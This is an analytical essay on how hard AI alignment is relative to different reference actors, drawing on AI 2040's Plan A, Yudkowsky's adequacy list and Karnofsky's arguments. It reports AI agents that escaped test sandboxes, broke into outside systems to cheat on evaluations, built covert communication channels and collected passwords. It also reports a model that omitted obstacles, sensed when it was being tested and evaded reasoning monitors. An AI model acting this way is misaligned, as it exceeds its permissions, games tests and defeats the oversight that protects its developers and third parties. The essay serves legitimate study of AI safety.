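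The plan uses methods from the middle of Martin's scale to produce researchers who can attempt levels 8 and 9. More time should help with the easier levels too. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies often train models on some coding tasks that are impossible to solve as intended, so the models can earn a reward only by cheating. Companies try to find and remove these tasks, but a perfectly clean data set isn't their top priority while they are racing. A slower project could fix this without any new ideas.

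### Where the alignment plan could fail

Kokotajlo says that people at MIRI expect things to go wrong before the aligned expert-level AIs exist, because somebody in charge would approve a design that only seemed aligned. The huge research workforce would then be untrustworthy. If containment still worked, developers could notice the problem and start again, so the plan would have turned a critical try into an ordinary one. If containment failed, the mistake would be fatal, and the first critical try would have come years before superintelligence.

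Governments may also pause AI development at the wrong capability level for solving alignment. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, developers should hand research over only to AIs that can automate both AI development and continuing safety work. Safety work may require conceptual research that is hard to check, and AIs may be comparatively bad at it. By the time they were good enough at it, they might also be able to speed up AI development enormously. AIs weak enough to contain might therefore be unable to solve alignment.

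A commenter under the announcement doubted that people would still have a choice about handing over power after living with millions of human-level AIs for ten years. Someone on the authors' side replied that governments could pause at a lower level if containment stopped working sooner, and could extend the pause if alignment took longer. Less capable AIs would probably take longer to solve alignment, though, and a longer pause gives the agreement more time to collapse.

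### Solvable, but probably not in time

Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time. He doubts that a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a billion AIs could solve it in a few years if they were really aligned, matched human researchers in ability, and thought a hundred times faster than people. But he expects that "we are not going to solve these problems in time".

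He is therefore judging S(p, a) for several actors facing much the same problem. He thinks humanity will probably fail if it relies on human researchers for a decade, probably succeed if it carries out Plan A really well, and probably fail if it behaves as he expects. This is close to the pessimists' comparison, except that his successful actor needs aligned AIs as researchers as well as patience.

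The AIs' speed matters as much as their number. At a hundred times human speed, they would finish one of the 25-year pieces of research in Soares's toy model in three months. But experiments that require training another AI would still be limited by how fast computers can train it.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why a few months' delay on the way to superintelligence wouldn't be enough. A misaligned AI may hide its misalignment until it is too late, so developers can't count on quick feedback. They may have to stop several times and repeat some training runs with a different design. Safer designs may also be less efficient, perhaps by a factor of five if developers insist on reasoning they can read. He adds that most things take more than three months, but three months would give the fast AIs in his scenario 25 years of thinking. This argument works only if developers can't yet trust the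 AIs, which is likely if they have been racing.

The scenario's deal may also come too late by Kokotajlo's own forecast. In July, his median estimate for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, but the president in the story doesn't propose the deal until 2029.

### What the route is worth

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his and his coauthors' estimates of the chance that governments do something like Plan A range from about 5 to 20 percent. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if they do. The chance that governments follow such a plan and avoid total catastrophe is therefore roughly 4 to 17 percent (0.05 × 0.85 to 0.20 × 0.85).

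The authors' written estimates are gloomier. Hamamoto, who went through the scenario's supplements again in October, reports a 3 to 15 percent chance that Plan A happens. Eli Lifland, the author who wrote the comparison of plans, gives it a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. Together, these estimates imply about a 2 to 11 percent chance that Plan A happens and avoids a takeover. Lifland puts the chance of a great future under Plan A at only 42 percent. People could keep AIs under control and still, for example, end up living under a dictator.

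These ranges include worlds that adopt the plan but would have survived without it, so they don't measure how much the plan improves our chances. Lifland estimates a 25 percent chance of avoiding takeover in a race at nearly full speed. If such a race is the alternative, Plan A adds 47 percentage points where governments adopt it. With a 3 to 15 percent chance of adoption, the overall gain is 1.4 to 7 points. All five authors who gave estimates think the race is the most likely path, with probabilities of 25 to 50 percent.

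The estimates in "AI 2040: Plan A" differ much more for a race than for the plan itself. Estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover in a race range from 10 percent (Kokotajlo) to 55 percent (Greenblatt), while those under Plan A range only from 70 to 81 percent. People with quite different views of how hard alignment is can apparently come close to agreeing about how well a careful actor would do. Part of that agreement may arise because the estimates come from people who chose to write the plan together. MIRI's staff would probably give it much worse odds.

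### How far the wisdom has to reach

Two of the common criticisms thezvi lists are that America would never do this and that China would never do it. He answers both with "Not with that attitude" and a challenge to find an alternative. That is a fair reply about America, because AI 2040: Plan A recommends that America make these good decisions, but it doesn't work for China, whose behavior the scenario claims to predict.

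One commenter thinks "AI 2040: Plan A" confuses what is good for China with what is good for Xi Jinping and the people around him. The deal would make ordinary Chinese citizens far richer but could leave those leaders, who would have to sign it, with less power. The reply was that the leaders would do worse without the deal, since they would probably lose the race to the United States and might then lose power entirely, or even their lives. This is a good reply if Chinese leaders believe that superintelligence is close, but its author admits that they currently treat AI as just another important economic and military technology.

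China could also sign the deal and cheat. The authors think a secret project would have less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, so it wouldn't be worth trying. They estimate that it would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that a leading lab had before the deal. A commenter on an AI Futures Project post objected that China would benefit from slowing America down even if its secret project failed. But the deal would also slow China's legal projects.

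The hardest part to believe may be that America stays wise from 2029 to 2040, through at least two presidential elections and at levels of government well below the president. A commenter on the announcement illustrates this with an invented story. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that quietly makes its AI smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and a computing cluster that harms fish. By the time they raise the matter with India, European and American companies seem to have copied the method. A month later there are signs that the method makes AIs more inclined to scheme, but the president is busy with a war and an environmental conference.

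In this story, the slowdown fails even though nobody is reckless. The commenter doubts that regulators could slow progress in algorithms by more than a factor of two, even with AI assistants. Plan A therefore requires a much greater idealization than a wise president, because it also needs fast, competent agencies in America and fairly competent ones in every other country with advanced AI.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo and his coauthors moved toward having America act alone at first, suggesting that it might be better to begin with domestic regulation and extend it to other countries later. Kokotajlo argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. This approach would require less of China and more of America, which would have to hold back its own companies before China had promised anything.

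### Other plans for a wise government

AI 2040 includes a more drastic option called Plan S, for "shut it all down". Governments stop the development of more capable models and ban research into better algorithms, but people can go on using existing models. AI 2040 is sympathetic to this option and says it might even be better than Plan A, but still recommends Plan A because it expects a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so into another race. It also expects alignment research to have less to work with while AI stands still, so less safety progress would be made before that race began.

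Much therefore depends on how long agreements last. If a deal has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60 percent chance of lasting 10 years but only a 28 percent chance of lasting 25. With a 1 percent yearly chance of collapse, those chances rise to 90 and 78 percent, and a long shutdown looks much better.

MIRI would also halt dangerous advances in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would do this while leaving people the current, safe applications. The halt would have no target year and would end only when development could continue without risking catastrophe. This fits MIRI's expectation that Plan A would fail before producing aligned expert-level AIs, since a halt doesn't require anyone to build them. But it would require governments to stay committed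 for as long as the problem takes to solve, as dath ilan's did.

Some commenters want to make a collapse of the deal less dangerous instead of trying to prevent one forever. One would destroy the factories that make advanced chips and the machines that equip them. This commenter estimates that rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the deal. The scenario's team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project would be a greater threat if nobody else had much computing power. A contributor from Lightcone, whose staff helped produce the scenario, prefers a milder version, in which governments sharply restrict the supply of computing power and let algorithms improve. The contributor thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Plan A instead builds enormous numbers of chips and holds back algorithms, so it depends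 more on both sides being able to destroy those chips if the deal fails.

Another commenter asked why Plan S leaves out human intelligence enhancement, which would give the actor greater ability as well as more time. They suspect alignment is far harder than Kokotajlo thinks, and wrote that for all we know, we could be further from understanding how to do it than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. On this view, people today should buy time and leave the decision about superintelligence to wiser successors.

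Kokotajlo replied that enhanced people might just race to superintelligence faster, and pointed out that many of the people building AI at Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent. He suggested that better public debate, or a rule that developers must prove their systems safe, might prepare the world just as well. He also thinks that raising the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations, as the commenter had in mind, would take at least 40 years and probably wouldn't happen even in 60. Other commenters were more hopeful about genetic methods that could work in a single generation, though these would still take as long as the children need to grow up.

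These replies don't settle how far away alignment is. The comparison with the Greeks isn't evidence about that either, but it shows how much Plan A depends on the answer. About 2,300 years separate Aristotle from the moon landing, and an AI thinking a hundred times faster than a person would need 23 years to do that much thinking. A billion researchers working on one problem should waste far less time than humanity did on its way to the moon. But if alignment needs anywhere near 2,300 years of thinking, the scenario's five-year pause is too short, and America would need an agreement that lasted for decades.

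## The AI developers of 2026 against a list of what an adequate project needs

Plan A can specify how wisely its America behaves, but the companies building AI today have an actual record. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022) provides a standard for judging that record. It lists what he thinks a project must have to build AGI without destroying the world. He wrote the list in 2017, long before most of the events in the record, when OpenAI was about two years old. He published it on May 30, 2022.

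### Six dimensions and their grades

Yudkowsky prefers to call a project either adequate or not. Someone had asked him for finer distinctions, so he used the grades token, improving, adequate and excellent. The first three look roughly like this:

| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in charge opposes the very idea of alignment | A contract gives control of the AI to researchers who understand alignment, not to the board | Everyone in command, including the board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
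| Research closure | Staff can keep a discovery secret, at some personal cost | A closed group inside the project keeps its results from outsiders | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
| Strong operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Staff encrypt their work and sign confidentiality agreements | A major government couldn't quietly steal the AI without unusual effort |
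| Common good commitment | Leaders don't openly praise dictatorship | Leaders explicitly want a good future for everyone | Leaders commit to preserving people's values and rights, and in the long run to what humanity would want if it knew more |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely see that AIs don't automatically obey | Leaders expect some difficulty, and the safety team does sound work | Someone who can invent deep new alignment methods leads the technical work |
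| Resources | Enough to attract more money and researchers | Enough to beat most of the field by a year on a chosen goal | A two-year lead over everyone else |

Yudkowsky counts a grade of "improving" as inadequate. If a project with adequate secrecy merges with one whose secrecy is only improving, he gives the combined project the lower grade.

He demands secrecy and security because he expects at least a year in which a project has an AGI that it can't yet safely use to stop other projects. During that time, anyone who obtained the code could strip out the safety measures, run the system at full power and destroy the world.

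Yudkowsky has little advice about reaching "excellent". Military-grade security, for example, would probably require the project to answer to officials he wouldn't trust with an AGI. He adds a fifth grade for resources, "unrealistic", for a single global project with far more computing power than anyone else and ten extra years to spend on alignment. He imagines that civilizations whose history diverged from ours centuries ago are surviving this way, but warns people on Earth not to try it, because the wrong people would end up in charge. That project closely resembles dath ilan's. "Adequate" is a lower standard, the least that he thought could work for a project on Earth.

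### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents ran on a research model OpenAI never intended to release, and they were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another through a channel they weren't supposed to have.

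OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the security team repaired an outage that the agents had caused, but did not understand its cause. Testing resumed, and within days the agents had breached Hugging Face.

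OpenAI also had software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but wasn't running it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used for ordinary ChatGPT users.

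OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left a connection open. The earliest case dated from April, and the two organizations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

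The oldest of the three models recognized that its target was real and carried on, while the newest stopped. Anthropic rightly cautions that three unplanned cases can't establish a trend. In September it disclosed a fourth case, involving a still older model. According to SecurityWeek, that model had accidentally made its exercise impossible to finish and tried to quit, but a flaw in the setup prevented it.

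On Yudkowsky's list, an adequate alignment mindset includes writing down the assumptions safety depends on and monitoring whether they are true. Both companies assumed their test environments were sealed, and neither checked well enough. The incidents also bear on operational security, though he was thinking of spies rather than escaping AIs. An adequate project would keep its AGI on servers with no outside connection, which would have kept these agents away from Hugging Face.

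These failures are evidence about both the difficulty of alignment and the developer's conduct. The missed alerts and the open connection were lapses that a more careful company could have avoided with methods it already had. The agents' willingness to break into another company to pass a test is evidence about what current training produces. But conduct played a part there too, since OpenAI found that an earlier training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating.

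The companies responded better than Yudkowsky had predicted. In his April 2022 announcement that humanity wouldn't solve alignment, he wrote that managers who saw signs of an AI planning to kill people would carry on, telling themselves that the evidence was uncertain and that rivals were close behind. He expected the signs to vanish soon afterward. The decision on June 27 fits this prediction fairly well. But once OpenAI understood what had happened, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

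That is some evidence against the prediction, but not a full test of it, because nobody thought these agents could kill everyone, and a few months' delay was a much smaller sacrifice for the companies than giving up on AGI would be. By November OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Inspectors without authority

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access to its systems and staff. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR.

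Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

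METR had faced less of this problem earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. The two studies addressed different questions, so the comparison is loose. Still, evaluators with closer access can end up knowing much more than they can show anyone else.

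Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had answered no before the arrangement began. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The ties don't show that METR has been lenient with anyone, and METR was open about how much Anthropic had redacted. Gyges's point that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority is harder to answer, because a bank can't do that to its supervisors.

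OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. On September 12, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors aligned and under control, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

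AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety program falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. The program also falls short of GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. But Apollo did secure the right to tell the public what it wasn't able to examine.

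OpenAI's latest test results show why outsiders need to see more than scores. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. According to the system card, a report on the model's risks, it also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of alignment, as its predecessor's were. Apollo's team plans to check whether people could detect a model's reasoning about subversion, which is closer to what outsiders need to know.

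The companies use outside evaluators, which Yudkowsky didn't ask for in any of his six dimensions. This doesn't make the companies' command more trustworthy, because the evaluators can't stop a training run. The evaluators improve risk evaluation, one of Carlsmith's three security factors, but leave restraint, another of the three, to the company.

### Secrecy or openness

Anthropic's redactions would count in its favor on research closure. Under Plan A's publication rule, they would be a violation.

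The two standards suit different situations. Yudkowsky assumes that developers have no agreement, so a careless rival can use any published advance at once, and a careful project can get time for alignment only by being ahead. Plan A assumes that inspectors already limit every developer. It favors letting other companies and countries catch up, for fear of what a few executives or a president could do with the only advanced AIs. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people deserve to know exactly what values a company is putting into such AIs. The two-year lead that Yudkowsky considers adequate would therefore be a danger under Plan A.

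In late 2026 there is no agreement and apparently no two-year lead. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities of those involved in the July incident. Without limits on rivals, publishing a more efficient way to train AIs would mostly help everyone race. But developers can publish accounts of safety failures without giving much away, and Yudkowsky's argument for secrecy gives them little reason not to. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, and by July 24 Anthropic had found three incidents of its own.

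Some critics object to the project's purpose. Yudkowsky's ideal developer would use its AGI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one, which amounts to exercising power over the entire world. One online commenter doubted that flawed people could hold such power for long without making a terrible mistake. The commenter would rather work out in advance how to give an AI humanity's considered values, then spread that knowledge so that whoever built AGI first could use it. The reply was that this theory almost certainly won't be ready in time, and that somebody has to stop reckless projects in the meantime. If the reply is right, the objection makes trustworthy command and commitment to the common good even more important, because satisfying the other four dimensions could make a developer that lacks these two very dangerous.

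### Slowing down together

A company only months ahead of its rivals may need them to slow down too, and competition law makes companies nervous about discussing a joint slowdown.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could hold safety talks. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported all this in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

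An allegation doesn't show that the companies agreed to anything, and executives can favor the same policy without making a deal. But the suit makes Amodei's request easier to understand. Courts and regulators have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to hold back a better product, because customers usually lose. An agreement to hold back a dangerous product could look much the same from outside. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

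How much this matters depends on what the companies would do if the law allowed it. OpenAI's pause after the July incident required no waiver, so the law doesn't excuse a company that fails to secure its own tests. The law is a more serious obstacle to a long slowdown, which could ruin a company that attempted it alone. A government could remove that obstacle fairly easily. If none does, and the companies race because they can't legally agree to stop, lawmakers will share responsibility for the failure with the people running the projects.

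### Karnofsky's case for muddling through

By Yudkowsky's standard, the leading developers are inadequate on at least resources, security and alignment mindset, and he thinks a project needs all six. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that humanity could survive without anything like an adequate project. (He also disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president and owns a significant stake in the company.)

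Yudkowsky had suggested that people aim to help humanity "die with dignity", since doubling a near-zero chance of survival leaves it near zero. In response, Karnofsky imagined a "minimal-dignity" future, in which the groups working on AI risk have essentially no growth in size or influence and make no surprising discoveries. Even then, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 percent. The difference between these estimates matters to anyone deciding whether to help, because doubling the odds raises a 10 percent chance of survival to about 18 percent but raises a chance of one in 10,000 by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

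His argument has two stages. In the first, developers build AIs roughly as capable as people, and these may be easy to align. They would have learned many human concepts from reading human text, perhaps including the idea of doing what a supervisor wants. A little training might be enough to make them act on that idea, if the training rarely rewarded deception. They might also have no ambitious goals of their own. Developers could improve their chances with fairly simple measures, such as training some AIs to expose others' misbehavior.

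In the second stage, the aligned AIs greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and people put them to work on alignment research, monitoring and computer security. The AIs might find an inexpensive method that also works on much smarter systems, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments act. Karnofsky expected most of this to look like a "dumpster fire" up close, with foolish decisions and flawed safeguards everywhere, but flawed safeguards can still prevent a disaster.

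He considered three objections:

- AIs might become far more capable than their supervisors so quickly that there is no time to use the human-level ones.
- Even human-level AIs might need ambitious goals to be that capable, and those goals might be misaligned.
- Attack might be so much easier than defense that a few misaligned AIs could defeat many aligned ones.

Karnofsky thought each was plausible but less than 50 percent likely. If each were just under 50 percent likely and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be a little over one in eight (0.5³), close to his figure of more than 10 percent. They are probably correlated, which would make it more likely that all three are wrong. But things could also go wrong in ways that aren't on the list. One reader suggested that aligned AIs might speed up capability research much more than alignment research or cooperation,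 and Karnofsky agreed that this was a major concern.

He also admitted that his picture lacked a security mindset, which Yudkowsky considers essential. Their disagreement is largely about whether several imperfect safeguards add up to a good one. They do if their flaws are unrelated and nothing is searching for them. But OpenAI's agents did search for weaknesses, found some that nobody had known about, and combined them.

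### How his argument has fared

Nobody can test the minimal-dignity forecast directly, because the field has grown since 2023 and now has people working inside the leading companies. Some of Karnofsky's reasons for the forecast have held up better than others.

His hope for the first stage depended on how developers trained their AIs. In 2023 they mostly trained models to predict text and added very little reinforcement learning, which he found encouraging. He guessed that they would come to use more of it, and they have. The elaborate cheating that OpenAI found came from reinforcement learning with the kind of inaccurate rewards he worried about.

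The evidence about ambitious goals is mixed. In its three incidents, Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Most of OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, but some stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the incident combined kinds of misbehavior previously seen separately, and that future AIs with longer-term goals would fail far more ambitiously.

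Karnofsky's simple safeguards did better. OpenAI's monitors would apparently have caught the agents, but nobody had switched the monitors on. This closely matches the world he described, in which simple measures work but companies forget to use them. The result is less reassuring for later systems, because newer models are getting better at evading such monitors.

Karnofsky also expected safety standards to spread before any law required them. He expected a few companies to adopt a vague, voluntary standard and others to follow to avoid looking bad, with a result that would be easy to game but still useful. Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators, Altman's promise to match it and OpenAI's weaker version follow that pattern closely. Karnofsky hoped governments would later copy the standard and enforce it, but the companies still decide how much the evaluators see.

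Another reader had argued in 2023 that disasters would serve as warnings before anything irreversible happened, citing Uber, whose self-driving division never recovered after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. OpenAI did call the July incident a "warning shot", and two companies made real changes in response. But nobody died, and OpenAI went on to release stronger models. The same reader wasn't worried about AIs escaping in the near future and wanted regulators to focus on deployment instead of training and research. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could be so confident, and the incidents of 2026 support his doubt, since all of them happened during testing.

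The least certain part of his case is how much time people will have between human-level AIs and much smarter ones. In 2023 he thought it might be only months, but that the AIs could do a great deal of safety work in that time. METR's study of how much AI is already accelerating research at Anthropic bears directly on this. Even with access to the redacted evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained quite uncertain about how to interpret it, and people outside the company can't see most of it.

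## Whether naming a reference actor makes difficulty a fixed fact

Yudkowsky's adequate project is one of many actors that writers have used as a reference when saying how hard alignment is. These actors differ in what they have and in what the writer holds fixed.

| Case | Actor | What the actor has | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dath ilan | A fictional civilization of about a billion people | One government, as much time as it wants, an average IQ of 143 | One critical try |
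| A century of retries | Ordinary human scientists | 100 years, and a fresh start after every fatal mistake | Human intelligence |
| The ten-level scale in *How difficult is AI Alignment?* | Any developer | The technique that defines each level | The AI's architecture, tasks and training |
| Carlsmith's two profiles | Our civilization, at any level of competence | More or less safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint | The technical facts "set by Nature" |
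| Carlsmith's ideal slowdown | A civilization that handles restraint well | A halt that covers everyone, with leaders who start and end it rationally | Human intelligence, one critical try, the risk of war and pandemics |
| Greenblatt's Plan A | Cooperating governments | About ten years and heavy spending on safety | Nothing explicit |
| The AI Futures Project's Plan A | A wise American government | A deal with China and a long pause | Human intelligence, and how other countries behave |
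| An adequate project | One AI developer | Good leaders, tight security, a two-year lead | Rivals who are racing |

Someone who says that "a competent civilization" could align a superintelligence might mean almost any of these, and could expect one to succeed and another to fail without contradicting themselves.

This makes published estimates hard to compare. In 2025 Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover under Plan A at 7 percent. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the risk of "total catastrophe" under Plan A was roughly 15 percent. They assumed different actors and estimated different outcomes, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean Kokotajlo is more worried. Greenblatt's actor is a group of governments that cooperate well for ten years, while Kokotajlo's is one wise government whose partners may cheat. A takeover could leave most people alive, and a total catastrophe could be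 a war that no AI started.

By Greenblatt's later figure of about 19 percent, he sounds more worried than Kokotajlo.

### Relative, but still a fact

One could answer that these are only careless labels. If we say exactly who the actor is, what it has and what counts as success, S(p, a) has one value, whatever anyone thinks. Similarly, someone walking forward through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are objective. Alignment could likewise have an objective 90 percent chance of success for dath ilan and an objective 10 percent chance for us. Two people who disagree about the chance for the same fully described actor can't both be right. Martin's claim that an AI's behavior is a "logical necessity" once we fix its design, tasks and training is a strict version of this argument.

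Philosophers who study difficulty mostly accept that it is relative to an agent. Gwen Bradford holds that no activity is difficult in itself, only for some agent or class of agents. Climbing Mount Everest may seem difficult for anyone because we assume the climber is human, but we can always imagine an alien who would find it easy. von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, calls this relativity plausible and widely accepted, but disagrees with Bradford about what difficulty consists of.

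Bradford says an activity is difficult if it requires intense effort. Von Kriegstein thinks this covers only one kind of difficulty. Carrying boxes and furniture down the stairs takes a lot of effort, but most people who try it succeed. Hitting two home runs in a softball game may take no more effort than playing badly, but most people would fail. So difficulty can also mean a low chance of success for some reference class, such as adults with average abilities, which is the kind S(p, a) measures.

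The distinction matters when people assign blame. Von Kriegstein imagines a dying boy who asks his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire, and his mother to hit two home runs. Both parents promise, and both fail. The mother has some excuse, because she could have tried her hardest and still missed. The father has none, because he knew how to do his task and it only required hard work. An AI company that skips safety work it knows how to do is like the father, while one that does all the work and still misses a hidden flaw is more like the mother.

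Von Kriegstein's account seems to support treating difficulty as a fixed fact, because a reference class has a success rate whether or not anyone knows it. We can estimate such rates for violinists by watching many of them attempt Paganini's caprices. But nobody has watched any civilization try to align a superintelligence, so if S(p, dath ilan) has a value, we have to estimate it by argument.

### How much of the actor to describe

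No one has ever described an actor completely, and if someone did, S would no longer measure how difficult the problem was. Suppose we described Plan A's America down to which researcher has which idea on which morning. Leaving aside any randomness in physics, that America either aligns its AI or doesn't, so S is 1 or 0 and shows only what happens in that one history.

To get a figure like 0.93, we have to leave some details open and average over the ways of filling them in, so the result depends on how much weight each way gets. Suppose a careful project succeeds 95 percent of the time if the head of safety research is excellent and 50 percent of the time otherwise. The phrase "a careful project" doesn't specify how many such projects would find an excellent head. If nine in ten would, S is about 0.91, but if only half would, S is about 0.73.

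Von Kriegstein faces a general form of this problem. He likes to think of an event's objective probability as the share of worlds allowed by the laws of nature in which the event happens. But there are infinitely many ways to measure a set of worlds, and it is hard to see how anyone could pick the right one without already relying on probabilities. He keeps the picture as a helpful way to describe probability but doesn't offer it as a definition.

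The standard of success also has to be specified. In a footnote, Carlsmith grants that deploying an AI safely isn't a yes-or-no matter. He says his model works for any standard, but someone has to choose one, for example by setting the chance of failure they will tolerate.

Incomplete descriptions don't always matter. We say a fair die has a one in six chance of landing on four without describing the throw, because nearly every reasonable description of the throw would give the same answer. If every sensible description of "a patient civilization" gave it a 70 to 95 percent chance of aligning AI, we could say, without more detail, that it would probably succeed. Estimates about alignment don't seem to be that stable yet. If Greenblatt's risk figure nearly tripled because he pictured a somewhat worse agreement, then "strong international cooperation" left out something important.

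### Actors who succeed by definition

Another way to fix the value is to define the actor as one that succeeds. If "competent" means "able to solve the problem", then a competent civilization will certainly align its AI, and we learn nothing about alignment from the claim. This is easy to do by accident. Carlsmith's competence profile lists how well a civilization would respond to each problem profile, so a more competent civilization does better by definition.

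Carlsmith avoids the circularity by saying what competence consists of. His recipe for reaching superintelligence safely includes making enough safety progress and showing enough restraint in the meantime. He jokes that, without more detail, this is like telling someone to "keep going up, and don't fall" when they ask how to climb Mount Everest.

A description of a reference actor avoids circularity if an observer could check it before the outcome is known. Dath ilan's passes this test, since an observer could measure its average IQ and count its governments. *Introducing Plan A* says that America "makes only good choices". That phrase would fail on its own, but the scenario also lists the choices year by year, so an observer in 2029 could check whether the president had proposed a deal to China.

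Naming real people as the reference actor also makes a claim about difficulty definite enough to be wrong. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader gives a 98 percent chance of human extinction, or at least of losing any real control over the future, if the leading companies carry on roughly as they have. The reader thinks it would almost certainly be too late if someone discovered and spread a very efficient recipe for superintelligence, unless it was "someone competent" like the leaders of MIRI. This claim could turn out to be wrong because the reader says who counts as competent. Without the names, it would be close to saying that the discovery would end well if the right people made it.

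A definition can also include a success rate without being empty, as long as the claim that uses it is about something other than success. In 2017, Yudkowsky defined a careful project as one that kept its chance of success above 25 percent, and he used that definition to estimate how much longer careful projects would take.

Claims about actors who fail need the same care. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that an aligned superintelligence is probably impossible for anyone moving at the maximum possible speed, just as nobody can make a safe car while spending nothing on safety. If "maximum speed" means devoting no time to alignment, his claim is nearly true by definition. It becomes a real claim about AI once someone estimates how long alignment takes, and Kokotajlo thinks it would take more than three months.

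### A patient actor may build something else

S(p, a) compares two actors on one problem. But an ideal civilization might not build the kind of AI ours is building. In the best case in *Introducing Plan A*, researchers replace today's "weird machine-learning-kludge-based AIs" with a more mathematical kind, then prove that the new AIs are aligned or at least willing to accept correction. A civilization that did this would have solved a different technical problem from the one OpenAI and Anthropic face.

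Smaller choices about how an AI is built also change the problem. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* suggests that agents made of several connected language models might be easier to align than a single large model trained end to end, because people can see more of how those agents reach their decisions.

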